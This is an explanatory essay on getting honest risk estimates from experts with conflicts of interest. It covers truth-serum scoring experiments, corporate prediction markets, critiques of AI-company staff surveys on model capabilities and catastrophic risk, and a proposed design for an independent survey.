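The formulas that recover the most private information from honest experts also give a liar the most influence, because they do both by magnifying the difference between estimates and predictions. Peker's method resists the false prediction because it counts only how many predictions are too high, and 9% was already too high.

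The median doesn't move. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that an expert who thinks her colleagues' estimates are too low can raise an average by exaggerating, but she has the best chance of bringing a median into line with her own view by reporting that view truthfully. That argument applies to an expert who wants the panel to reach the number she believes is right. One who wants the lowest possible number can still gain by moving her estimate from above the median to below it, particularly if others do the same. If D also reports 0%, the median drops from 5% to 4%.

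When weights come from test questions, an engineer can't increase her weight by lying about the accident, because the organiser has already set it from her answers about valves. But if she answered those well, her lie will get a large weight in the group estimate.

### Anonymity, larger rewards and outsiders

Anonymity removes the fear of being identified, but it does little to reduce the influence of loyalty or self-image, and nothing to reduce the influence of owning shares in the company. Payments can also compromise anonymity. Under the Bayesian truth serum, everyone who gave the same answer gets the same information score, so a manager who sees the payments may be able to work out who said yes. The organiser therefore has to pay staff without going through their employer.

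Larger rewards can work if the organiser can afford them, but they also magnify the scheme's other faults. The optimistic yes-thinker, whose prior differs from her colleagues', can expect to score 0.07 points more by falsely answering no. At $100 a point, that is $7, which her dislike of lying may outweigh. At $3,300 a point, it is over $200, which could tempt her to lie even if she has no stake.

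Rewards are more effective against bribes than against stakes that experts already have. Wüthrich and colleagues consider a construction company that offers each expert a share of the city's spending on flood barriers. The company has to pay that share on the whole project, including the part the city would have built anyway, while a small bribe changes the experts' reports only a little. If the organiser's budget is large enough compared with what the company could gain, the company does better to offer nothing, and the experts then have no reason to lie. An employer who pays bonuses for reassuring survey results is in a similar position. The result doesn't help with an engineer's loyalty or existing shares, which cost the employer nothing extra.

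Adding people with no stake reduces each insider's influence. Suppose 100 outsiders join the 100 staff in the accident survey. A false no is now worth $500 to an insider instead of $1,000. If the outsiders know nothing about the plant and all say no, the yes share is 30% in the risky world and 10% in the safe one, and an insider's margin for the truth falls from 0.30 to 0.19. Because of this smaller margin, the price per point falls only from $3,300 to about $2,700, and the organiser has twice as many people to pay. He also has to allow for the outsiders when he reads the published yes share, because their answers lower it.

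Outsiders are much more useful if they have seen some of the same evidence. *Divide and Confer* (2025) notes that comparing reports works well when people's information overlaps so much that no one person's is essential, but is impossible when each person holds a unique piece. An inspector who has visited the plant can contradict its staff about corroded pipes. If only one engineer has seen a test result, the organiser can't use outsiders' answers to check hers.

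### Separating answers from prospects

Whoever pays the stake can remove part of the incentive to lie at no cost. The web company could calculate each user's refund from the other users' reports. No user could then raise her own refund by lying, so even a small payment for honesty would be enough for someone who cares only about her own money. The users could still agree to help each other by all reporting bad service. If the employer agrees, the organiser of a risk survey can use the same method for a bonus that depends on the survey, but not for a share price.

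Academic conferences face a related problem because people who submit papers often review their rivals' papers too. A reviewer can improve her own chances by giving every rival the lowest mark. Researchers have designed selection rules under which a person's reviews can't affect whether her own paper is accepted, but a reviewer who cares only about her own paper then has no reason to read the others carefully. Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026) prove in *PeerBTS* that a rule that treats everyone alike and collects only reviews can't both keep people honest and reward effort.

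They solve this with second-order predictions, asking each reviewer to predict how many of the others will approve a paper. The robust truth serum then scores her review and her prediction. The conference fills most of its places based on the reviews and reserves a few for a lottery, in which reviewers with higher scores have a better chance. The lottery has to include people whose papers have already been accepted. Otherwise, a reviewer could remove a strong competitor from the lottery by helping her paper get accepted on merit. Including them means the conference may end up with fewer papers than planned.

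Even with settings chosen to show nearly the largest difference, the best predictors' share of the lottery in their simulations was only about 20% higher than that of people who predicted poorly or at random. Lyon and colleagues also had data from a workshop with 60 reviewers and 53 submissions, where predictions of the average final score were off by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, which suggests reviewers can predict each other reasonably well. The simulations didn't include people who try to game the system, and Lyon and colleagues say that the scores basically reward people for going along with the group. The reward therefore favours honest reviews if the group is honest, but it would also favour flattering reviews if everyone expected them.

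Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, let voters care about the result itself. In their example, a university department votes on whether to hire someone. Some members want the candidate regardless of her quality, some oppose her regardless, and the rest want her only if she is good. Everyone states a preference and predicts the others' answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium without any payments, and no group of voters can gain by deviating together. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that this result depends on the members knowing how large each faction is.

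Their rule is designed to find what the majority would want if it knew the facts. If most of the plant's staff want the survey result to be "safe" even when the plant is dangerous, the rule returns "safe", which is the right result for a vote. An organiser who wants to know the risk would need a panel where such people are a minority, and would have to know how many there are.

An organiser of risk surveys can borrow the conference's principle by having engineers assess only other companies' plants. This works best if a plant's rating has no effect on its rivals, because otherwise an engineer can gain by calling a competitor's plant dangerous. The organiser also loses the private knowledge of the people who work at each plant. If the question is whether a whole technology is safe, every engineer in the industry has a stake in the answer, so assigning them to other plants doesn't remove the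 conflict of interest.

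## What experiments show when lying pays

To test whether a payment makes people more honest, researchers need a way to measure how often they lie. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people whether they recognised a list of names and terms, a third of which didn't exist. Anyone who claimed to recognise the invented items was lying, careless or mistaken.

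### Money for a false answer

In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses said which of 72 items, such as historical figures and philosophical terms, they recognised, and estimated how many others would claim to recognise each one. Weaver and Prelec gave some of them a reason to lie by paying 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. They also told some participants that a scoring method published in the journal *Science* rewards truthful answers, and promised $25 each to the top third of scorers. They asked everyone else to be honest and gave $25 each to a random third of them.

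In a second experiment, 117 students answered 60 items online, and the bonus for recognising an item was 25 cents. Students in the truth-serum groups earned $1.50 per point of information score, and after each item they saw how much each answer would have paid. The table shows the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bonus nor truth serum | 20% | 24% |
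| Bonus for recognising items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The bonus alone more than doubled the false claims, but it had almost no effect on people who were also in a truth-serum group. People in these groups still recognised nearly as many real items as people with neither incentive, so they weren't simply more reluctant to say yes. Some false claims were probably honest mistakes. In the second experiment, more than half of the people with only the truth serum claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term.

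Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. Those who signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth-serum group. The experiment had no control group with neither the oath nor the truth serum, so it can't show whether the oath helped.

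In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked participants to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, paying more for heads and high numbers. Nobody could check an individual report, but a large honest group should report heads about half the time. As Lehmann describes the experiment, one group read that an algorithm would measure how truthful they were and that the top third would receive 50 cents. A second group also saw their scores after each report, and a control group got neither. The announcement reduced the bias towards profitable answers, and showing people their scores made little further difference.

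### The wish to look good

People tend to exaggerate their generosity when it costs them nothing. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 members of an online panel to vote on giving $4 per person to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. The majority decision was binding for one group and hypothetical for the others. Barrage and Lee ran a similar experiment with students in 2010, using two different public goods. The table gives the share who voted to donate. Barrage and Lee's figures are averages across the two goods, as Lehmann reports them.

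| | Barrage and Lee | Weaver and Prelec |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vote | 40% | 44% |
| Hypothetical vote | 81% | 76% |
| Hypothetical vote with an honesty claim | 66% | 47% |

The honesty claim removed about nine tenths of the exaggeration in one study but just over a third in the other. Weaver and Prelec suspect differences in the instructions may explain this. Their groups also averaged fewer than 30 people, too few to rule out a remaining exaggeration of 20 percentage points. In Barrage and Lee's study, the claim worked no better than warning people about the bias beforehand, and it increased honesty only among women and inexperienced respondents.

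Baillon and colleagues tested peer betting on a mildly embarrassing subject. In the autumn of 2020, 642 students in the UK answered eight true-or-false statements about their behaviour in the previous week, such as whether they had broken official COVID-19 guidance by standing less than two metres from the next person in a queue. Some students received a flat fee. Others received the same fee and saw the share of people who had answered "true" the week before. The rest bet on whether that share would rise or fall, at one penny per percentage point.

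Betting raised the share of "true" answers by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Seeing the earlier figure without betting had no clear effect. In a second version of the survey, which asked whether each thing had happened at least twice rather than at least once, betting made no difference. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to play down their own responsibility for something that has happened twice, which would mean that the bets worked only when people had little to hide.

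Nobody knows what the students had done, so Baillon and colleagues had to treat extra admissions as a sign of honesty. In the first week, some of those admissions may have had another motive. The researchers took the starting figure from a survey that paid a flat fee, so a student who expected the bets to make others more candid could profit by answering "true" whatever she had done. In the second week, they used the first week's betting results as the starting figure, which should have weakened that motive, and the effect was still almost as large.

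A better test would identify false admissions as well as false denials. *More is not always better* describes such a test with 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each played one of two dice games in which they could earn money by cheating, then answered a question about whether they had cheated. In one game, the researchers could observe the cheating and compare it with the answers. The study evaluated randomised response, which uses chance to disguise individual answers, but researchers could test payments for honesty the same way.

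### Admitting misconduct

John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists in 2012 about ten questionable research practices, including fraud. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers rewarded respondents by donating to charity on their behalf. They told one group, but not the control group, that the scoring method rewards truthful answers, and gave that group a link to Prelec's original paper.

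According to Lehmann, the honesty claim raised admissions slightly. The increase was larger for practices the psychologists considered harder to defend, as we would expect if the claim reduced lying, because people have less reason to hide practices they think are acceptable. But here too, the researchers couldn't check whether the additional admissions were true. Van de Schoot and colleagues repeated the survey in 2021 and found similar results.

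John and colleagues also asked what percentage of psychologists had used each practice, and how many of those psychologists would admit it. Lehmann objects that the second question shows the researchers expected people to lie. He argues that the scheme therefore can't have rewarded honesty, because Prelec's theorem assumes that everyone else is honest.

That claim is too strong if the organiser scores answers against the share of people expected to admit the practice. A respondent who thinks 40% of people have used a practice, and that half of them would admit it, would predict 20% yes answers. As the accident survey showed, honest answers can still score better than lies when respondents allow for other people's lies in their predictions, although the advantage is smaller.

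An organiser who asks respondents only how common a behaviour is, and uses their estimates as predictions of how many will admit to it, can reward denial. Loughran and colleagues did this in a 2014 study of offending, with questions such as whether respondents had driven while drunk and what percentage of their peers had. Suppose that 30% of respondents have driven drunk and everyone estimates this correctly, but a third of the drunk drivers deny it. Only 20% then answer yes, so each of them scores ln(0.20/0.30), or −0.41, while everyone who answers no scores ln(0.80/0.70), or 0.13. Respondents who were told that the scoring rewarded honesty still reported a greater willingness to offend, even though the formula may have favoured denial.

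### The claim or the formula

The main objection to these experiments, raised by Lehmann and by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, is that participants in most of them knew only that honest answers were supposed to earn more. They would presumably have behaved the same way if the researchers had never calculated any scores. The experiments therefore show what happens when people believe the claim that honesty earns more, but provide little evidence about Prelec's formula. Lehmann concludes that the claim is effective, and finds it ironic that researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than any of the formulas.

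The donation votes support this objection. In Weaver and Prelec's group with the honesty claim and no prior training, a vote to donate was more common than predicted and scored 0.35, while a vote against scored −0.10. There were fewer votes to donate after the claim, even though the formula scored them higher. The claim also reduced lying about coin flips, where the formula gives nobody a reason to be honest even if the others are, because everyone already knows how honest reports of a fair coin would divide.

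Many of the studies also paid a fixed bonus to the top third of respondents instead of a set amount per point. Lehmann points out that this distorts the scheme, because someone competing for the top third doesn't necessarily want the highest average score. Only participants who know the scoring formula can exploit this difference, as an expert who has studied it might.

Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closest to testing the scores themselves. They gave 27 people the list of 60 items without asking for honesty or explaining the payments. Participants made no predictions. They were paid based on scores from the second experiment and saw the payments after each item.

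Overall, they claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the group that had heard the honesty claim. But their false claims became less common as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they made the fewest of the three groups. The difference was statistically significant compared with the control group, but not compared with the group that had heard the honesty claim.

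This is evidence that people can learn to respond to the scores, but the sample was very small and nobody earned a bonus for lying. In the second experiment, one group did have such a bonus, and that group's false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. The group had also heard the honesty claim, so feedback may only have made the claim more convincing. Either way, participants needed dozens of similar questions to learn from. A panel assessing one rare disaster gets no such practice unless the organiser first runs a training survey on another subject.

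A simpler scheme lets the organiser explain the payments in full. In Baillon and colleagues' first study, 210 US students had to choose which of two boxes of coloured balls was the "actual" one. Before choosing, they could draw a ball from the actual box, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Some received a flat fee, some bet on what the others would choose, and some earned 20 pence for each correct choice and lost 20 pence for each wrong one.

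Students who bet on one another were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than those on a flat fee. Paying for correct choices made students 23 points more likely to do it. Nearly everyone understood the incentives, as only four of the 210 failed a final quiz on them. But the students had hardly any reason to lie about what they had drawn, and even those on a flat fee usually chose the box that their ball pointed to. The study is good evidence that a reward can make people work harder when their pay doesn't depend on the correct answer, but it doesn't test whether the reward can overcome a motive to lie. The health survey did test that, with the same kind of explanation, and its results were mixed.

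Lehmann reports on two trials of the Peer Truth Serum, one with students grading one another's work and one with online workers answering questions about themselves. Participants were told the scheme's basic features, which is more than a bare claim but less than a full explanation. Data quality improved slightly in both trials, but it is unclear how well participants understood the scheme.

### Whether the honesty claim is true

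Lehmann thinks the claim could be deceptive because the organiser can't know beforehand that honest answers will earn the most. He compares it to the "bogus pipeline", a technique in which psychologists connect people to a machine and falsely tell them it detects lies.

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, honesty scored higher on average in the groups that were told it would. In those groups, claiming to recognise an invented item scored between −0.93 and −0.99, and denying it scored about 0.3. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for the group that had only the 10-cent bonus. In that group, a false claim scored 0.23 and an honest denial 0.08, because people exaggerated more than the others had predicted.

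The claim that honesty would earn more was therefore partly self-fulfilling. Honesty earned more because enough participants were honest, and they were probably honest partly because they believed the claim. If they had ignored it and pursued the bonus, the same formula could have rewarded them for lying. An organiser whose experts all have a stake in the same answer has much less reason to expect most of them to be honest.

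He could instead say that truthful answers earn the most if most other people are truthful too. That is closer to what Prelec proved, but it also gives experts a reason to wonder how honest their colleagues will be. Weaver and Prelec argue that explaining more can confuse people or encourage them to game the system. Lehmann worries that, in the longer term, respondents who learn that the simple claim isn't always correct may stop trusting researchers' instructions.

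### When payments made no difference, or did harm

In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, workers on Mechanical Turk played many rounds of peer prediction, in which each received one of two signals and reported one to the organiser. The researchers explained the general rules and displayed the payments for all four possible outcomes. Lehmann reports that players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than honesty. A control group paid a fixed fee told the truth more often.

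In the accident survey, honest staff expect $75 or $77.78 under the peer-prediction payments worked out earlier, depending on their opinion. Each would receive $88.89 if everyone answered no, so coordinating on that answer is tempting. Lehmann notes that coordination was unusually easy in Gao and colleagues' game because players could learn from round to round. The game also favoured the fixed fee, because reporting a signal took no effort. A fixed fee might do worse when experts have to research their answers.

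Other studies found no significant effect. Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* repeated a test in which Schoenegger had reported that an honesty claim changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on subjects such as torture and free choice. They published their analysis plan in advance and put the same seven questions to 706 people in the UK. The truth-serum group was given the usual honesty claim and offered a £1 bonus for the top third. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of a flat-fee group on any question. The difference on one question narrowly missed their strict significance threshold, and they caution that the study could have overlooked small effects.

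This result casts doubt on the idea that the claim reliably changes how people answer ordinary opinion questions. It doesn't show that the claim fails when lying pays, because participants had no obvious reason to lie about determinism or modesty. Schoenegger and Verheyen also asked one group to predict other people's answers alongside giving their own, without a bonus. That group's answers differed significantly from the control group's on one question, which is weak evidence that making second-order predictions can change people's own opinions. An organiser can avoid this problem by collecting all the experts' own estimates before asking for any predictions.

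Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found in 2022 that an honesty claim made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language skills, but it made people slightly less likely to leave a pre-selected answer unchanged, which suggests they took a little more care. In a 2025 study by Baillon, Tereick and Wang, a Bayesian market, where people answer by buying or selling an asset, produced no more truthful reports than simply asking. Lehmann finds this hard to reconcile with the success of peer betting, because the two schemes are very similar.

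### From pocket money to careers

Most participants were students or people who answer online surveys, and they had little to gain from lying.

| Study | Participants | What a false answer could gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec, experiment 1 | 133 people at two universities | About $4 for claiming every item | $25 for the top third |
| Weaver and Prelec, experiment 2 | 117 students | About $9 for claiming every item | $1.50 per point on each item |
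| Baillon and colleagues, health survey | 642 students | Avoiding mild embarrassment | Pence per statement |
| John and colleagues | More than 2,000 psychologists | Hiding misconduct in an anonymous survey | Donations to charity |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen | 706 people in the UK | Nothing obvious | £1 for the top third |

In their first experiment, Weaver and Prelec deliberately made the reward for honesty larger than the reward for lying. A one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33, twice the $4.17 that a participant could gain by claiming every item. To keep the same ratio for an engineer with $1,000 at stake, an organiser would have to offer her an expected reward of $2,000, or $200,000 if she feared losing a job worth $100,000.

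Even these sums hold only if people respond to large stakes as they do to small ones. Participants who had only the 10-cent bonus could have claimed all 72 items without being caught, but on average they claimed 43 and gave up $2.89. Many people will evidently give up a few dollars to think of themselves as honest, but we can't infer that they would give up a promotion.

The psychologists most closely resemble professionals whose careers are at risk, but their survey was anonymous, which made telling the truth much less risky. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that even substantial payments might not persuade people to admit stigmatised behaviour, and that anonymity may work better. Baillon and colleagues kept their health survey anonymous by having Prolific pay the students without seeing their answers, so the researchers did not learn the students' names.

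Experts may also be harder to convince than students. Barrage and Lee found no effect on experienced respondents, and Lehmann warns that the claim may not work on panels of experienced men. A risk analyst who follows a link to Prelec's paper can read that the guarantee depends on her colleagues' honesty, which she has good reason to doubt if they all work for the company whose safety she is assessing.

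## Estimates about one's own organisation

Several large companies have run internal prediction markets on their own results and later checked the forecasts. In these markets, employees buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 46 cents, the traders as a group give the event a 46% chance. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it and profit if they are right, so the market rewards accurate forecasts even when they are unwelcome.

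### Optimism in company prediction markets

From April 2005 to September 2007, any Google employee could trade on questions such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a project would finish on time. They traded in an artificial currency, which Google converted each quarter into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) compared these markets with others at Ford and at Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials.

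| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun | Weekly sales, new car features | Prices, economic figures, politics |
| Prizes | $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Optimism | Traders overpriced good outcomes by about 10 points | Traders overpriced new features by about 11 points | None overall |

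Almost all of Koch's markets concerned outside events, so we can learn little from the result there about how people judge their own company, and Koch's traders may have been as attached to their employer as Google's were. At Ford, betting on a good outcome always meant buying a contract, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't separate optimism from a general preference for buying. In the abstract of the final paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) mention an optimism bias only at Google.

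At Google, traders' errors depended on the subject. Traders overpriced success by about 24 points for projects with a deadline. The estimated bias was 9 points for product quality and 4 for demand, neither clearly different from zero. Traders underpriced outcomes that were good for Google by 11 points when the question concerned outside news. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) reports that, on questions with only two possible outcomes, the better outcome for the company traded at an average of 46% and paid out about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally.

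People were most optimistic about what they and their colleagues controlled. This optimism could be tactical, since Google showed the prices on its internal home page and an employee might want management to think well of a project. Friends of a project's team were more likely than other traders to bet on good outcomes. The estimated effect of being on the team was about as large, but too imprecise to rule out zero.

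Other evidence suggests that much of the optimism was sincere. New employees were more optimistic than others, and most of them came straight from university with little idea how often deadlines slip. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the price of good outcomes in the internal markets rose by an extra 3 or 4 points, and the effect disappeared within a couple of days. A passing good mood explains this better than a plan to impress management. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that tactics, overconfidence and inexperience all played a part.

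The bias also faded, from about 21 points at the start of the period to none by the end, although employees still had the same reasons to make their own projects look good. Experienced and successful traders bet against the optimists, and people who lost money tended to stop trading. Despite the bias, the markets at Google and Ford had squared errors about a quarter lower than those of the companies' own experts, though the Ford result could be chance (p = 0.10).

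In a survey about a rare disaster, respondents can't correct an optimistic colleague by trading against her, and she doesn't find out at the end of the quarter that she was wrong. If Google's staff needed more than two years of regular feedback to lose their optimism about deadlines, people estimating their employer's catastrophic risks for the first time probably have a similar bias, and the organiser has no outcomes to measure it against.

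Managers don't always welcome accurate forecasts, either. At a company-wide meeting, a Google executive joked about the "lack of brown-nosing" after traders correctly predicted that the company would again fail to hire someone for a senior post. The company changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at different companies in which senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of company markets as mixed.

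### Asking staff what an AI model can do

AI developers have started to use staff surveys as evidence about the risks of their own products. Anthropic included such surveys in its system cards (the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, which might speed up progress faster than safeguards could follow. The model already did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer settle the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the list of questions and summaries of the company's later conversations with respondents.

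The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven participants chose the most reassuring answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five didn't. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

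METR's most serious objection is that the answer options are too coarse. An employee who gives the model a 45% chance of replacing a researcher would tick the same box as one who gives it 0.1%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR recommends adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It also points out that AI could dramatically speed up research that people still direct, so ruling out full automation leaves part of the danger unexamined.

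The survey's wording may also have steered people. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule in or out, and its opening line called the survey one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers it plausible that this framing made reassuring answers somewhat more likely.

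Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers introduces another bias, even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of the 16 respondents think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the opposite of what they believe. Three believers and three non-believers then give worrying answers. If the company contacts these six, it corrects the three false alarms, but it never contacts the believer who ticked the reassuring box by mistake. It therefore counts three believers instead of four, which matters in a survey this small.

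METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But Anthropic sent its follow-up questions in direct messages, so the people who ran the survey knew who the respondents were. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Anthropic wrote that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

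METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this judgement on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way.

### When the employer's mission depends on the risk

The pressure can also push estimates in the opposite direction. In April 2023, Conjecture, a London AI safety company, asked its staff for the probability that AI will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey received 23 responses, 22 of which counted for each question (Conjecture, 2023). Its wording is close to that of the AI Impacts survey from the same year, so the two surveys' medians are roughly comparable.

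| Cause of the catastrophe | Conjecture staff | AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|
| People's inability to control AI | 70% | 10% |
| Any, including misuse | 80% | 5% |

Nobody at Conjecture gave an estimate below 10%. The company notes that the question specified no time frame, and that respondents were supposed to account for how much Conjecture's own work and other safety research might help.

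Nothing in these figures suggests that the staff were dishonest. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone are more likely to join a company that tries to prevent it, and once there they work with colleagues who agree. But an employee there who privately came to believe that the risk was 1% would be questioning the point of her job, as would a power plant engineer who called the plant dangerous. The survey recorded what the staff say about AI in general and had no question about how much risk Conjecture's own work creates or prevents.

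### How well outsiders predicted the answers

A 2021 survey of people at AI safety organisations is unusual because some outsiders publicly predicted its results. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several research groups and funders. The employee asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. The mean estimates were 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

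Before publishing the results, he posted *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* and invited readers to guess them. One reader, whose own answer to the first question was 4%, predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6%. Another predicted the mean for each organisation.

| Organisation | First question: predicted | First question: actual | Second question: predicted | Second question: actual |
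|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI and Berkeley | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| MIRI | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Open Philanthropy | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |

All ten predictions were too low. The reader correctly expected MIRI to be the most worried and the Berkeley group the second most, but underestimated four of the five organisations by a wide margin on at least one question. The reader attributed this to being relatively optimistic about AI. The survey's organiser, who considered the risk high, had overestimated how worried researchers were. In 2017 he estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put a risk much like the one in the first question above 10%. In the survey, 58% of those who named one of these organisations did.

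Each of them expected other people's views to be closer to their own than they were. A few comments under a blog post can't show how common this is, but they show how large the errors can be even among people who follow the field closely. The neutral pivot moves the average answer away from the average prediction by twice the gap between them, so the first reader's 16-point error would have raised the group's estimate by 32 points, from 30% to 62%. Pivoting is meant to use predictions by the respondents themselves, who should know their colleagues better than these outsiders did, but equally large errors by respondents would have distorted the estimate just as much.

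The gap may also have come from who replied. Another survey of similar people around the same time had 75 respondents and asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. Because that question covers more cases, its answers should have been higher, but the mean was 23% and the median 10%. MIRI supplied about 19% of the respondents who named an employer in the first survey and 2% in the second. The second survey also used a list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low numbers seem normal. A surprising result can therefore reflect the mailing list or the answer form, and a formula that treats surprise as private evidence would wrongly count these effects as such evidence.

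Some people in the field also say they adjust their numbers for the audience. In the discussion of the results, one person recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest estimates in an earlier survey, even though they thought it was anonymous, because they feared making the community look weird. After two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high numbers, the same person noticed that they had unintentionally given lower probabilities than usual on questions such as whether AI will transform the world within ten years.

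AI Impacts tried a similar exercise in *Metasurvey* (Grace, 2016), which invited the public to take a copy of its survey of AI researchers and guess the median answer to each question before anyone saw the results. Grace wanted to find out whether people learn anything unexpected from such surveys. She also mentions a survey in which philosophers predicted each other's views and were wrong about the most popular view in four of thirty cases. Expert communities can evidently misjudge their own opinions, and the accuracy of second-order predictions depends on how well experts know what their colleagues think.

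None of the published accounts of the Anthropic, Conjecture and 2021 surveys mentions paying staff by a Bayesian truth serum or similar rule, or asking respondents to predict each other's answers. The people who guessed the results in 2016 and 2021 were mostly outsiders, so nobody could compare a person's prediction with her own estimate. The closest thing to a tested scheme for estimates about one's own employer is still the prediction market, which needs an observable outcome to settle bets.

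### A design for one company

Suppose an independent research institute wants to know how dangerous an AI company's staff think the company's products are. It asks them for the probability that, by the end of 2035, one of the company's models will play an essential part in an accident or attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The hypothetical design below combines the methods that seem most useful for this.

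| Element | Failure it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The institute invites all technical staff and recent leavers | The company picks a small or sympathetic group | People decide whether to reply |
| Respondents can enter any probability | Broad answer options hide small risks and large differences | Few people can tell 0.1% from 0.01% |
| Each predicts her colleagues' answers | The institute can't tell a common view from an unusual one | People misjudge their colleagues |
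| Nobody can link names to answers | Staff fear for their jobs | Loyalty and company shares |
| Outsiders answer the same questions | All the staff share a stake | Outsiders lack inside knowledge |
| Everyone answers test questions | Sincere optimism and overconfidence | Skill may not carry over to disasters |
| A truth serum sets part of the pay | Careless answers and weak motives to lie | Large stakes |
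| The institute fixes the analysis in advance | Selective follow-up and reporting | The company can refuse to take part |

#### Questions and anonymity

The institute gives the survey a neutral title and explains the question to everyone before they answer, so it doesn't need to contact anyone afterwards. Each person enters her own estimate as a percentage or as odds, such as 1 in 500. After submitting it, she predicts on a new page what percentage of the other staff will give an estimate of 1% or more. A short practice question beforehand tests whether she can distinguish the chance of a disaster from the share of colleagues who are worried about one.

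A separate payment company sends out single-use links. It knows people's names but sees only the amount it owes for each link, while the institute sees the answers without names. The employer sees neither set of data. The institute publishes no results for groups of fewer than ten people. It collects no free-text comments, because colleagues might recognise someone's writing style.

#### The comparison group

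The institute recruits 40 outsiders who have tested the company's models, for example at universities and evaluation bodies. It also surveys a rival company and asks all three groups about both companies. The results might look like this.

| Respondents | Median risk from company A | Median risk from company B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of A | 1% | 3% |
| Staff of B | 4% | 1% |
| Outsiders | 3% | 2% |

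A's staff consider their own company a third as dangerous as its rival, while outsiders consider it one and a half times as dangerous. General optimism about AI would lower the staff's estimates for both companies, so asking about both helps separate that optimism from a preference for their employer. The comparison doesn't show why they have this preference. They may be loyal, frightened, or aware of safeguards that outsiders have never seen. They may also gain by making a competitor look bad, so the institute needs estimates from outsiders too.

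#### Test questions

Over the year before the survey, staff and outsiders forecast events at the company whose outcomes the institute can check, such as whether a model will ship on time or how soon outside testers will get past its safeguards. Cooke's classical model could turn the answers into expertise weights, but here the institute mainly wants to measure optimism, as Cowgill and Zitzewitz did. If staff give good outcomes an average chance of 60% and only 45% of them happen, the bias is 15 percentage points. The institute needs more than 40 unrelated questions to distinguish a bias of that size from bad luck, because with 20 questions chance alone typically moves the result by 11 points. Repeated feedback may also reduce the bias before the main survey, as it seems to have done at Google.

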